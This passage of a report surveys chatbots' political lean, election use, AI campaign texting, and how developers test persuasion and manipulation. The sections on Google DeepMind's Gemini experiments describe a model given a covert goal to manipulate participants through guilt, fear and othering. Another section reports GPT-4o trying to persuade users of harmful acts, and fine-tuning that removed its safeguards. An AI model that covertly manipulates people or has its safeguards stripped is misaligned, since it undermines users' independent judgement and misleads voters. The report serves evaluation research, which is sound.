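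The models may also have treated "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request for a conservative answer. The researchers doubt that this explains everything, because the models that leaned furthest left also shifted the most to the right. They think this pattern fits adapting to the audience better than following a request. But the correlation between lean and shift (0.80) is based on only six models, and its 95% interval runs from about zero to 0.98.

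The Princeton audit found adaptation in the same direction, but much less of it. A chat history is a weaker signal of a user's politics than a stated party. A long answer can also present both sides, whereas a multiple-choice question forces the model to pick one. If the imbalance in the questionnaire study carried over to everyday use, users known to be conservative would get answers adjusted to suit them, while most others would get the left-leaning default.

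A more basic problem with calling any of these scores a model's ideology is that most audits of language models don't use the methods political scientists have developed over decades to estimate the ideology of legislators, judges and social media users.

### When a chatbot has to choose

The slant looks far larger in other tests. *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of a TechCrunch story, describes a study by the design studio Convovo. Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97% of its answers, while SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92%.

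Neither model simply followed local opinion. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones. Search results may have contributed to these choices, since a Christian conservative voter guide appeared in the results for 39% of Grok's answers.

A forced choice exaggerates a lean, because a model that rated every Democrat slightly above every Republican would pick the Democrat 100% of the time, just like a model with an extreme preference. OpenAI also objected that the test used the developer interface and doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The Princeton count of 2 recommendations in 576 answers supports that objection, although it covers only ChatGPT and questions that allowed hedging. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that chatbots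 have recommended candidates and made factual errors about voting.

Grok's answers also show that not all models lean left when they have to choose. *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* (Vivek, 2026) describes an analysis of six chatbots that handled political questions very differently, some with clearer partisan slants than others. The overall effect on the public therefore depends on which chatbots people use. In a Pew survey from February, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), 44% of American adults said they used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini and 8% Grok, so a slant in ChatGPT could reach more than five times as many people as the same slant in Grok.

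These leans may not last, because companies can change a model without announcing it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that one-off audits are not enough, and that researchers should ask models the same wide range of questions every day or week and record the answers. MIT researchers are leading a project to document what major AI systems say about elections, according to MIT News' *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*.

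### How many people ask AI about elections

The Princeton researchers estimate that between 8% and 40% of American adults have used AI for election information, depending on how the question is asked. The 8% comes from a Pew survey of 5,273 adults in October 2026 (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). The 40% comes from two nonprofits, the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center.

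Other surveys fall in between. In a May 2026 poll of 1,892 registered voters, *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) found that 15% were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* covers news in general, using figures from August 2025. The table ranks these results by size.

| What people reported | When | Share |
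|---|---|---|
| Using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections | October 2026 | 8% of adults |
| Getting news from chatbots often or sometimes | August 2025 | 9% of adults |
| Using chatbots to get news | February 2026 | 13% of adults |
| Being likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates | May 2026 | 15% of registered voters |
| Getting news from chatbots at least rarely | August 2025 | 25% of adults |
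| Having used AI for election information | Before the midterms | 40% of adults |
| Reading AI summaries above search results | February 2026 | 60% of adults |

The two August figures come from the same survey respondents and differ only in whether they include people who answered "rarely". The share also depends on which group is measured. In October, 8% of all adults were using chatbots for election information, compared with 15% of chatbot users. Fewer people also say yes when asked about one election than about elections in general, and people's plans in May may not match what they did in the autumn.

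Search engines probably cause the most confusion. A survey that asks about "AI" may count the summaries above search results, while one that asks about chatbots should not. Many people don't distinguish these summaries from ordinary search results, and *Voters are using AI to fact check* says of them, "They'll just think they Googled something." In the May poll, 62% of voters expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates, about four times as many as expected to use a chatbot, though not every search produces an AI summary.

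Most people who consult chatbots about an election want facts. In *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), about 76% of these users said in October that they had looked for candidates' positions, 71% had checked something they had heard or read, and 40% had wanted suggestions on how to decide whom to vote for. These percentages come from 427 people, so each could be off by almost 6 points.

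On these numbers, a slant could reach far more people through the facts that chatbots emphasise than through outright recommendations. Among a million adults, 80,000 (8%) ask chatbots about the election, and 32,000 of them want help in choosing. If each of the 80,000 asked once and got an outright recommendation as rarely as in the Princeton audit, about 110 would receive one. The other 79,890 would still get answers that emphasise some facts over others. About 600,000 of the million also read AI summaries when they search, though often about things other than politics.

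Records of actual chats don't rely on people's memory. Evertune's *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms* reports about 650,000 prompts a week on Republicans or Democrats in August 2026, but about 40,000 on the midterms. The figures come from a commercial panel, and it is unclear how well its members represent voters. They suggest that people ask about politics far more often than about an election, which the surveys above would partly miss.

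### Campaigns that text voters with AI

Some campaigns now openly use AI assigned to persuade voters, mostly by text message. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), a person nearly always writes the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. One company, Convos, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and had signed up about 50 by July 2026.

Ace Parsi, a Democrat who ran for a House seat in West Virginia, told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI" but used chatbots to text voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) explains that campaigns give these chatbots approved material and instructions on how to engage voters. The chatbots record what people care about, and some also try to change their minds. The approved material gives a campaign some control over accuracy, but the campaign also chooses which facts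 the material includes.

Most people who receive these texts ignore them. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, another of the companies, told NPR that 5% to 10% of people respond, and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. That would be 5 to 20 long conversations for every 1,000 people texted. By July 2026, his company had sent 2.5 million texts that year and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations.

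Nobody has published a measurement of how these conversations affect votes. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, write that fundamental questions about the technology's effectiveness remain open. As a rough guide, the American conversations that Lin and colleagues studied moved voting intentions by about 2 percentage points at most. If 25,000 text conversations did as well, they would produce

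25,000 × 0.02 = 500 votes,

spread across all the company's campaigns.

The real number could be higher or lower. New facts might move voters more when they are about a little-known House candidate, but most people who answer a campaign's text will probably send only a line or two. Those who reply may also have already decided how to vote. The chatbots could help a campaign in other ways, for example by showing it which issues to stress in its advertising.

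Campaigns are reluctant to discuss any of this. Santalucia says clients want to protect their methods and aren't sure how the public will react. People who run covert influence operations have even more reason to keep quiet. AI companies can report the operations they catch on their own services, but not the ones they miss or the ones that run on freely available models. Counting an operation's posts and followers doesn't show whether it changed anyone's mind.

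### Does one party use these tools more?

Experts told NPR that Republicans have adopted AI faster than Democrats. This is mostly the impression of people in the business, since NPR also says it is hard to tell how many campaigns use AI to text voters. Santalucia says Democratic campaigns are more hesitant about new technology. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist whose organisation encourages conservative campaigns to adopt new technology, suggests that Democrats worry more about AI's effects on the environment and unions.

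Some companies on the left have also decided against it. Nathan Rifkin, who helps run a texting company for progressive groups, told NPR that the risks outweigh the benefits, because a chatbot that speaks for a candidate might give false information, or someone might provoke it into saying something offensive.

In the May poll, voters' plans to use a chatbot to learn about candidates did not clearly differ by party. Among people who planned to vote Republican, 17% said they were likely to use one, compared with 15% of those who planned to vote Democratic. If the poll included about 800 of each, the margin of error on that 2-point gap would be nearly 4 points. The share was lower, at 9%, among undecided voters, whose choices a chatbot might influence most.

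Chatbot use for election information varies more by age than by party. In Pew's October survey, 11% of adults under 50 used chatbots for this purpose, compared with 4% of older adults. A politically slanted chatbot would therefore reach a larger share of younger voters than of older ones.

Even a large Republican lead in texting might have had little effect in 2026. Suppose Republican campaigns held 100,000 AI conversations and Democratic campaigns held 50,000. If each conversation raised the chance of a vote for the campaign's party by 2 percentage points, Republicans would gain a net 1,000 votes nationwide. To gain 100,000 votes at that rate, they would need a lead of 5 million conversations.

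## Risk assessments that test manipulation on people

Records of chatbot use rarely show whether anyone changed their mind, but a developer can test this directly when it assesses a new model's risks. Google DeepMind did so for Gemini 3 Pro. Akbulut and colleagues describe nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, covering public policy, finance and health. They measured how prone the model was to manipulate people and how effective it was at changing their beliefs and actions.

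### A chatbot with a hidden goal

Each experiment had three stages:

1. Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, this was their support for a proposal such as work requirements for Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, or a single national minimum wage in India. In the other experiments, they divided a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two food supplements. The researchers had invented the funds and supplements.
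2. About a third of the participants read information cards that favoured one option. Another third talked with Gemini, which had a covert goal of winning them over but was under instructions not to invent misinformation or deceive them. The rest talked with Gemini under a prompt that gave it the same kind of covert goal and told it to use particular manipulative techniques, which the paper calls cues.
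3. Participants gave their opinion again, and then had two chances to act on it.

The two versions of Gemini differed only in their prompts, one restrained and one manipulative. Even the restrained version does not meet Akbulut and colleagues' definition of rational persuasion, which requires the persuader to be open about its goals.

In the policy experiments, each participant's six cards all supported the same side. One American proposal was to end federal funding for the public broadcasters NPR and PBS. A card in favour said that the government allocates hundreds of millions of dollars a year to public broadcasting, while a card against called the money a tiny fraction of the federal budget. Both statements can be true, so the comparison group had already seen selected facts and reframing.

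### Measuring changes in belief and behaviour

The policy experiments had four measures:

- **Belief strengthened.** This applies to people who started neutral or on the persuader's side. It counts those who moved at least half of the remaining distance to that end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80.
- **Belief flipped.** This applies to people who started on the other side, and counts those who crossed the midpoint of 50.
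- **Petition.** This counts people who agreed to sign a petition for the persuader's side.
- **Donation.** This counts people who gave up part of a bonus of $3, £3 or ₹180 to support a campaign group on that side.

The campaign groups were fictitious, which participants learned only afterwards. The researchers barred participants from leaving the browser window so that they couldn't look the groups up. This also prevented them from checking the chatbot's claims, as they might have done at home.

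The belief measures discard a lot of detail. A move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip, but a move from 5 to 45 does not. The results therefore can't be converted into the average shifts in points that most other persuasion experiments report.

Akbulut and colleagues express their results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who didn't. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 card readers and 200 chatbot users start on the other side, and that 50 of the card readers and 80 of the chatbot users flip. The odds are 50/150 for the cards and 80/120 for the chatbot, so the odds ratio is

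(80/120) / (50/150) = 2.

A ratio of 1 would mean that the chatbot did no better than the cards. The ratio in this example is 2, but 40% of chatbot users flipped compared with 25% of card readers, which is less than twice as many. The number of extra people also depends on the starting rate. If only 2% of card readers had flipped, then with an odds ratio of 2, just under 4% of chatbot users would have flipped. That is about 2 extra people in every 100 instead of 15.

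### More manipulation without a clear gain

In the policy experiments, Gemini used at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of its replies under the manipulative prompt and in 8.8% under the restrained one. The table shows participants' outcomes as percentages calculated from the published counts.

| Policy outcome | Cards | Restrained Gemini | Manipulative Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
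| Belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |

Both versions of Gemini clearly beat the cards on the first three measures. For flipped beliefs, the odds ratios were 1.83 for the restrained version and 2.10 for the manipulative one. The difference in donations, the fourth measure, could be due to chance. The two versions of Gemini did not differ significantly on any of the four measures, although one had used cues more than three times as often.

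The manipulative prompt may still have helped a little. The share of people who flipped was about 3.6 percentage points higher with it than with the restrained version, and the counts imply a 95% interval from about 2.5 points lower to nearly 10 points higher. The experiment can rule out a very large benefit on policy views, but not a moderate one.

The contrast between the two groups was also smaller than it appears from the percentages, because each conversation had at least five exchanges. If cues appeared at random, a five-reply conversation would contain at least one 84% of the time under the manipulative prompt and 37% of the time under the restrained one. Many people in the restrained group probably encountered some manipulation too.

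The petition result is weaker evidence about behaviour than it seems, because participants saw a petition that matched their final opinion. A persuader that changes more people's minds therefore also gives more people the chance to sign for its side. If everyone who began on the persuader's side stayed there, about 69% of card readers and 77% of people who talked with the manipulative version ended up on that side. In that case, 49% of those card readers and 52% of those who talked with the manipulative version signed. On this rough calculation, Gemini mostly changed which side people were on, and made them only slightly more willing to act.

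### Why counting cues doesn't predict harm

A count of manipulative cues leaves out everything else a chatbot does to persuade. Both versions of Gemini could also give reasons and evidence, the most effective approach in the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. A model that uses part of a reply to make someone feel guilty may have less room for an argument that would have convinced them. The measures of belief and behaviour capture the combined effect of manipulation and any legitimate persuasion.

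Cues may also differ in their effects. In the policy conversations, people's beliefs and behaviour changed less when the model appealed to fear or guilt. Their beliefs changed more when it attacked an outside group or tried to make them distrust the sources around them. A total that weights every cue equally could therefore rise while the model became less persuasive.

These correlations are weak evidence about what each cue does, because Akbulut and colleagues didn't randomly assign individual cues or correct for the number of correlations they tested. For example, the model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting, and that resistance would then explain both the appeal and the lack of change.

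The counts are also uncertain. Another AI model judged whether each reply contained a cue. It was right 95% of the time on clear examples labelled by experts. On harder cases, it agreed with human labels only 57% of the time, and about 30% of the replies it flagged had no cue according to those labels. People also disagreed about the hard cases. In a small sample, the experts' labels matched the AI judge's only slightly better than chance, and matched ordinary people's no better than chance.

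These errors probably don't explain the whole gap between 30.3% and 8.8%, but they make it harder to compare models with similar scores. The score also depends on whether the participant is a person or an AI model. When an AI model played the participant, Gemini used cues in 64.5% of its replies under the manipulative prompt and 22.3% under the restrained one. Akbulut and colleagues think simulated participants behave differently from real ones, and they could also prompt Gemini more aggressively when no real person was involved.

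Counting cues is still useful if manipulation is wrong even when it fails. Akbulut and colleagues think it is, because trying to bypass someone's reasoning doesn't respect their right to decide for themselves. But a developer that wants to know how many minds a model could change has to measure that separately, because a model that dropped its least effective appeals to guilt would get a better propensity score but might change just as many minds.

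### Finance, health and the strength of the cards

The two prompts did produce different effects outside public policy, as the table shows.

| Outcome | Cards | Restrained Gemini | Manipulative Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |

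In finance, the manipulative version was significantly better than the restrained one at strengthening beliefs. In health, it did significantly better on both belief measures, and the restrained version was significantly worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs. No measure of behaviour differed significantly between the two versions in any of the three domains.

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that Gemini was most effective in finance and least effective in health, but this ranking depends heavily on the cards it was compared with. The manipulative version strengthened the beliefs of 59% of people in health and 49% in finance. Yet its odds ratio relative to the cards was 1.04 in health and 4.76 in finance, because the health cards worked much better than the finance cards. The researchers suggest that people found the health cards, which were presented as focus-group reviews, more convincing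 than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards.

The restrained version may have struggled in health because the supplements didn't exist, so a model that couldn't invent anything had few facts to use beyond the description it had been given. Participants rated its knowledge at 2.8 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for the manipulative version. This explanation would fit the idea that a truth constraint weakens a persuader most when true facts are scarce. Akbulut and colleagues suspect instead that Gemini's safety training on health topics made it stick closely to its instructions and become repetitive.

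The AI judge counted cues only in the policy experiments, where the researchers had checked its work. It is therefore unclear whether the manipulative version persuaded people in the health experiments by using more cues, inventing details, or being livelier in conversation.

### Differences between India and the other countries

Outcomes in India differed significantly from those in the UK or US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and US differed from each other in only 5 of 12. In policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to take action, but fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. An evaluation that tested only British and American participants would have missed these patterns.

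However, these comparisons pool the people who talked with Gemini and the people who read cards. If Indians were more willing to sign petitions, they would sign more in every group, even if Gemini had the same effect in every country. To show that AI influence differs between countries, the researchers would need to compare the gap between the Gemini and card groups across countries, but they calculated their odds ratios for the three countries combined.

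The experiments also covered different topics. Indian participants considered farm subsidies, a national minimum wage and gig workers' rights, while British participants considered private schools, high-speed rail and facial recognition. Some of the differences between the countries may come from the topics or from the value of the bonus that people had to give up.

### Cues, false claims and selected facts

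Akbulut and colleagues chose the eight cues in the table after consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics. The last column compares each cue's definition with the report's categories of false claims and reframing.

| Cue | What the AI judge looked for | Link to false or misleading claims |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to guilt | Making people feel that they have done wrong, or would by not acting | None needed |
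| Appeal to fear | Exaggerating real dangers or inventing new ones | May involve either |
| Othering and maligning | Giving an outside group bad qualities or blaming it unfairly | May rest on incomplete information |
| Doubt in one's environment | Making people distrust those around them, or institutions such as the media | None needed |
| Doubt in one's perception | Undermining people's trust in their memory or judgement | May deny what really happened |
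| False promises | Offering a reward that is very unlikely to appear | Misleads about a future reward |
| Social conformity pressure | Pressing people to follow the norms of a group | None needed |
| False urgency or scarcity | Pressing for a decision by stressing limited time or supply | May invent the limit |

Several of these cues can involve falsehood, but none directly measures false claims or misleading selection of facts. By these definitions, the three earlier messages about a $17 minimum wage contain no manipulative cues, even though the one about job losses is false. The appeal to what "decent people" think would count as one.

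The measures of belief and behaviour have the opposite problem. They would register the effect of any of these messages, but would not show whether a claim was true or false. They would also understate the total effect of reframing and selected facts, because the cards used both. If the cards and the chatbot each flipped 40% of people by stressing the same facts, the odds ratio would be 1 even though the emphasis had an effect.

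Participants may not have noticed how one-sided the conversations were. Both versions argued for one side, but when participants rated how balanced and objective a view of policy each provided, the restrained version averaged 3.7 out of 5 and the manipulative version 3.5. Many people may have taken the selected facts at face value.

Comparing the two versions of Gemini doesn't isolate the effect of false claims either, because the restrained prompt both left out the manipulative techniques and told the model not to make things up or deceive. The researchers also didn't report how accurate either version's claims were, so it is unclear how well that instruction worked.

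A fuller test would use four prompts, one for each combination of having or not having a truth constraint and using or not using manipulative techniques. Researchers would also need to check each conversation for false claims and for true statements used to mislead. A neutral comparison group would show how much of the cards' effect came from persuasion.

### No results by political direction

Akbulut and colleagues randomly assigned whether the model argued for or against a policy, but they don't report the effects separately for each side in the main results or the appendices. The published survey questions don't cover party or ideology, so readers also can't tell whether voters on one side were easier to persuade. The cue counts also combine arguments for both sides, so the overall figures could hide a political difference.

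A breakdown into "support" and "oppose" wouldn't be enough, because supporting a proposal is left-wing in some cases and conservative in others. Supporting work requirements for Medicaid is usually a conservative position in the United States, while supporting the removal of tax breaks from private schools is usually a left-wing one in Britain. The researchers would first have to label each argument as left or right, and arguments about some proposals, such as police use of facial recognition, don't clearly fit either label.

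The groups would then be small, at about 76 people each, because the 1,362 Americans in the policy experiment were split among three proposals, three conditions and two directions. Even with the two versions of Gemini combined, only about 70 people per proposal and direction would have started on the other side and so been able to flip. The margin of error on the difference between the two directions would be about 17 percentage points, so the study could detect only a very large political advantage on any one proposal.

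### From the experiment to Google's threshold

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of rules for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets a critical level for each type of risk. A model reaches the level for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, enough that it could reasonably be expected to cause additional severe harm compared with a world without generative AI. Google calls this level exploratory and says it may change substantially.

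Under the framework, Google first sets an alert threshold meant to warn it before a model reaches the critical level. If a model crosses that threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and plans a response, usually more safeguards. If it decides that the critical level is still distant and the risks are acceptable, it may adjust the alert threshold instead. A model that reaches the critical level needs a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before general public release.

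Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) applied these rules using an earlier experiment with 610 people in the UK. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but wasn't significantly better at changing people's beliefs or behaviour. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had reached neither the critical level nor the alert threshold. It relied mainly on the results for beliefs and behaviour, because the critical level is defined by what a model can do to people.

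Relying on the effect makes sense because the cue counts predict it poorly. But the comparison of the two models could have missed a real improvement. Only 421 of the participants were in the chatbot condition that Google reports. Even if that many people had talked with each model, half of whom started on the other side, the margin of error on the difference in flipped beliefs would be nearly 10 percentage points.

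Google says the results weren't near the alert threshold, but it doesn't give a figure for that threshold in its account of the manipulation test, so outsiders can't tell whether an odds ratio of 2 is far below it or fairly close. The framework also doesn't define how large a change in belief counts as "substantial".

Experiments of this kind can't measure severe harm directly, because causing it would be unethical. Akbulut and colleagues used small donations and invented products instead. King (2026) notes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the study, that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour in the real world. The risk could be greater outside the laboratory, because someone might talk to the same chatbot for months, or smaller, because people can check claims and talk to friends. Google DeepMind plans to study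 audio, video and images, and is looking for ethical ways to test deeply held beliefs.

Google has continued to assess its models against this threshold, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a chapter on harmful manipulation.

A developer can also test for manipulation without human participants. *CogManip* (2026) had an AI judge score models on 15 manipulation strategies, which measures their tendency to manipulate but not the effect on people. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes a game in which Grok tries to make another AI model say a secret codeword within 15 turns. Grok 4.20 won 8% of the games, down from 13% for Grok 4, and xAI concluded that its persuasive abilities didn't pose a significant risk. Yet in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, an older model, Grok-3, had moved British participants' views by 9 to 12 points. Winning the codeword game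 may take quite different skills from changing a voter's mind about immigration.

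## Automated tests, risk thresholds and legal requirements

It would be unethical to test whether a chatbot could talk real people into murder, and even harmless experiments need hundreds or thousands of participants for each new model. Many assessments therefore use a second AI model in place of a person. These tests can finish in minutes, but their results may not apply to people. Meanwhile, companies and governments have had to decide how to treat persuasion in their safety rules.

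### Testing whether a model is willing to persuade

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, introduced the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation. It measures whether a model tries to persuade, regardless of success, because an argument that fails with one person may work on another. The test has three steps:

1. The model receives an instruction to convince a user of a statement. GPT-4o plays the user, whose starting belief in the statement is between 0 and 20 out of 100.
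2. The two models talk for three rounds.
3. Another model labels each of the persuader's messages as an attempt or not, and a separate check picks out refusals.

The 600 statements fall into six equal groups: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial subjects, conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and plainly harmful acts such as torture or human trafficking. Every model tried to persuade the user of the harmless statements. GPT-4o also tried to persuade the user of the plainly harmful ones in 59 of 100 cases, and Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about 30%. GPT-4o refused every time the researchers asked for direct help with the same acts, so its safeguards apparently covered persuasion less well than direct help.

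Those safeguards were also easy to remove. After Kowal and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training designed to get around them, its rate of attempted persuasion rose from 48% to 93% on mass murder and from 67% to 100% on human trafficking.

The scores depend somewhat on which models label the conversations and play the user. When five different models labelled the same conversations about harmful acts, GPT-4o's attempt rate ranged from 56% to 65%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the user, it ranged from 57% to 74%, partly because GPT-4o refused less often. The original labelling model agreed with human labels 84% of the time overall and 77% of the time on harmful acts. It could not grade how hard a model was trying to persuade, and picked the right level on a 100-level scale only about 2% of the time.

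The evaluation counts every attempt to persuade the same way, whether it uses true facts, lies or reframing. The model is always told to persuade. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) describes a version without that instruction, which tests whether a model will promote a claim unasked. So far that version covers one small model, and it doesn't count attempts to argue against a claim.

### A warning line at 60%

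*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, 2025) proposed a numerical threshold for persuasion. The laboratory recruited 8,913 people to discuss topics such as nuclear energy, self-driving cars and a ban on disposable plastics. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 10, talked with a model that argued against their view, and then rated their agreement again. The laboratory counted any shift toward the model's position as a success.

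A model that succeeds more than 60% of the time crosses a "yellow line", which calls for stronger safeguards and controlled release. Crossing a further "red line" would mean halting development or release, but the laboratory said single conversations couldn't test for it. Success rates with people ranged from 41.1% for Qwen 2.5 72B to 63.1% for Claude Sonnet 4, the only model over the yellow line.

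This measure counts a person who moves from 5 to 6 the same as one who moves from 1 to 10, and there was no comparison group to account for drift. It also ignores people who moved away from the model's position, who were about 28% of those who talked with Qwen and 15% of those who talked with Claude. Subtracting them from the successes leaves roughly 13% for Qwen and 48% for Claude, a much wider gap than the one between their success rates.

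The laboratory offered 60% as a practical early warning and didn't derive it from an estimate of harm. The threshold also doesn't depend on whether the model's claims are true. A model that persuaded 65% of people with accurate evidence would cross it, while one that persuaded 55% with false claims would not.

### Simulated people are easier to persuade

The laboratory repeated the test with OpenAI's o4-mini playing the voter. On average, models succeeded with 76% of simulated voters and 51% of real people. The table shows the nine models tested both ways.

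| Persuading model | Success with people | Success with simulated voters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.1% | 93.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.3% | 88.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.4% | 85.6% |
| o4-mini | 54.3% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.1% | 87.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 47.2% | 61.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 47.2% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4o | 43.5% | 89.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 41.1% | 49.1% |

The simulation does not exaggerate every model's result by the same amount, which makes it less useful for comparing models. GPT-4o came second with simulated voters and second to last with people. The rank correlation between the two columns is roughly 0.5, where 1 means the orders match and about 0 means they are unrelated. Seven of the nine models cross the yellow line with simulated voters, but only one does with people.

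Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models, using simulated voters for all its new persuasion tests. In conversations that tried to reverse the voter's opinion, success rates ranged from 82.2% to 98.8%. In a second test, where the model had to win a vote for or against a proposal, the rates ranged from 65.3% to 94.4%. Every model would therefore be over the 60% line in both tests, so the line no longer distinguishes between them. ByteDance's Doubao model came last in the first test and first in the second.

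Liu, Yu and colleagues also trained two Qwen models to resist persuasion, using 9,566 records of how people behave. This reduced the smaller model's average opinion change by 62%. Such training could protect AI agents that negotiate with one another, but it does not protect a person reading a chatbot's arguments.

Results also depend on which model is the target. In one experiment in *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), Gemini 3.1 had an estimated effect of 0.67 on Gemma 4 and 0.54 on GPT-5.4 Mini, but almost exactly zero on Claude Sonnet 4.6. A developer that chose Claude as its simulated voter might conclude that Gemini couldn't persuade anyone.

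Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) studied why ordinary simulations fail in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*. They asked people for their opinion after every message from GPT-5. About half barely changed their opinion, while the others changed theirs a lot early on and then drifted partway back. An AI model that was only told to play a person didn't reproduce these patterns.

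The researchers then built a simulated person with an explicit set of linked beliefs. Each argument changes the probability of the beliefs it concerns, which in turn affects the main opinion. Another AI model rated how human the conversations seemed on a 100-point scale. This version scored 81, compared with 80 for real people and 65 for the ordinary simulation. The choice of simulation also changed which persuader looked best. Because the ratings came from an AI model, the high score doesn't prove that the new version predicts how much real people will change their opinions.

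### Rankings that change with the task

Different automated tests favour different models, even when the simulated person stays the same. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published automated tests on the same 15 models. Seven models came first in at least one test. Among the eight tests that gave consistent results when repeated, the average rank correlation was only 0.25. It was 0.35 for the ten smaller models and zero for the five most capable, the models that safety rules are mainly about.

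One reason is that some models refuse some tasks, and a refusal normally scores zero, the same as a failed attempt. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked in the top two on four of the five tests of rational persuasion, but in the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation. It refused every round of a codeword game like the one xAI used for Grok.

Models can also refuse indirectly. In one test, which asked models to write misleading evidence for a false answer, GPT-5.6 Sol instead corrected the falsehood in 64% of its texts. When it argued for the false answer, it convinced the simulated reader 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across models. It may have argued only for the more plausible falsehoods, in which case the 91% would overstate its skill. Still, its low overall score was clearly due more to refusals than to a lack of skill.

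Measuring a model's persuasive ability separately from its refusals matters because someone can remove its safeguards, as Kowal and colleagues did with GPT-4o. A developer can measure that ability by testing a version that hasn't yet had its final safety training. Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend using several tasks, reporting refusals separately from success, and checking whether a persuasion score just tracks general ability. In one of their tests, the correlation between persuasion scores and general ability was 0.90.

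Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, found even less consistency in which models manipulate most. They tested six models on six tasks. Across the first five, which included bargaining, debating and selling a product, the average rank correlation between tasks was 0.055. The model that manipulated most in the debates manipulated least when selling. With only six models, any single correlation could be far off, but together they give no sign of a general tendency to manipulate.

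Unlike most persuasion tests, their sales task classes each answer as accurate, misleading or false. A scripted buyer asks five factual questions about a product, and software compares the answers with a record of the product's real features and defects. This works because the record contains every relevant fact. No such record exists for the minimum wage, so a political version would need experts to agree on which facts a fair answer must include.

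### How company frameworks treat persuasion

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for before releasing a model. The first version, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. The highest risk level for persuasion described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

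In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories of risk tracked by its Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will instead handle persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The framework now tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

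Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework again in August 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked its mention of the framework to the April 2025 announcement.

OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, and its definition includes election interference and campaigns to manipulate public opinion. It describes three levels of danger for each of cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls OpenAI's approach "exploratory" and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing models beforehand.

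Monitoring can catch a group that uses ChatGPT to run hundreds of fake accounts, but not one that uses a freely downloadable model. It would also miss a slight slant in ordinary answers, because no user would be breaking a rule.

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set thresholds for weapons and for AI that automates AI research, but none for persuasion. Anthropic said it didn't yet understand persuasion well enough to make commitments about it. Google is the only one of these three companies that has defined a critical level for harmful manipulation and tests its models on people.

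### What the law requires

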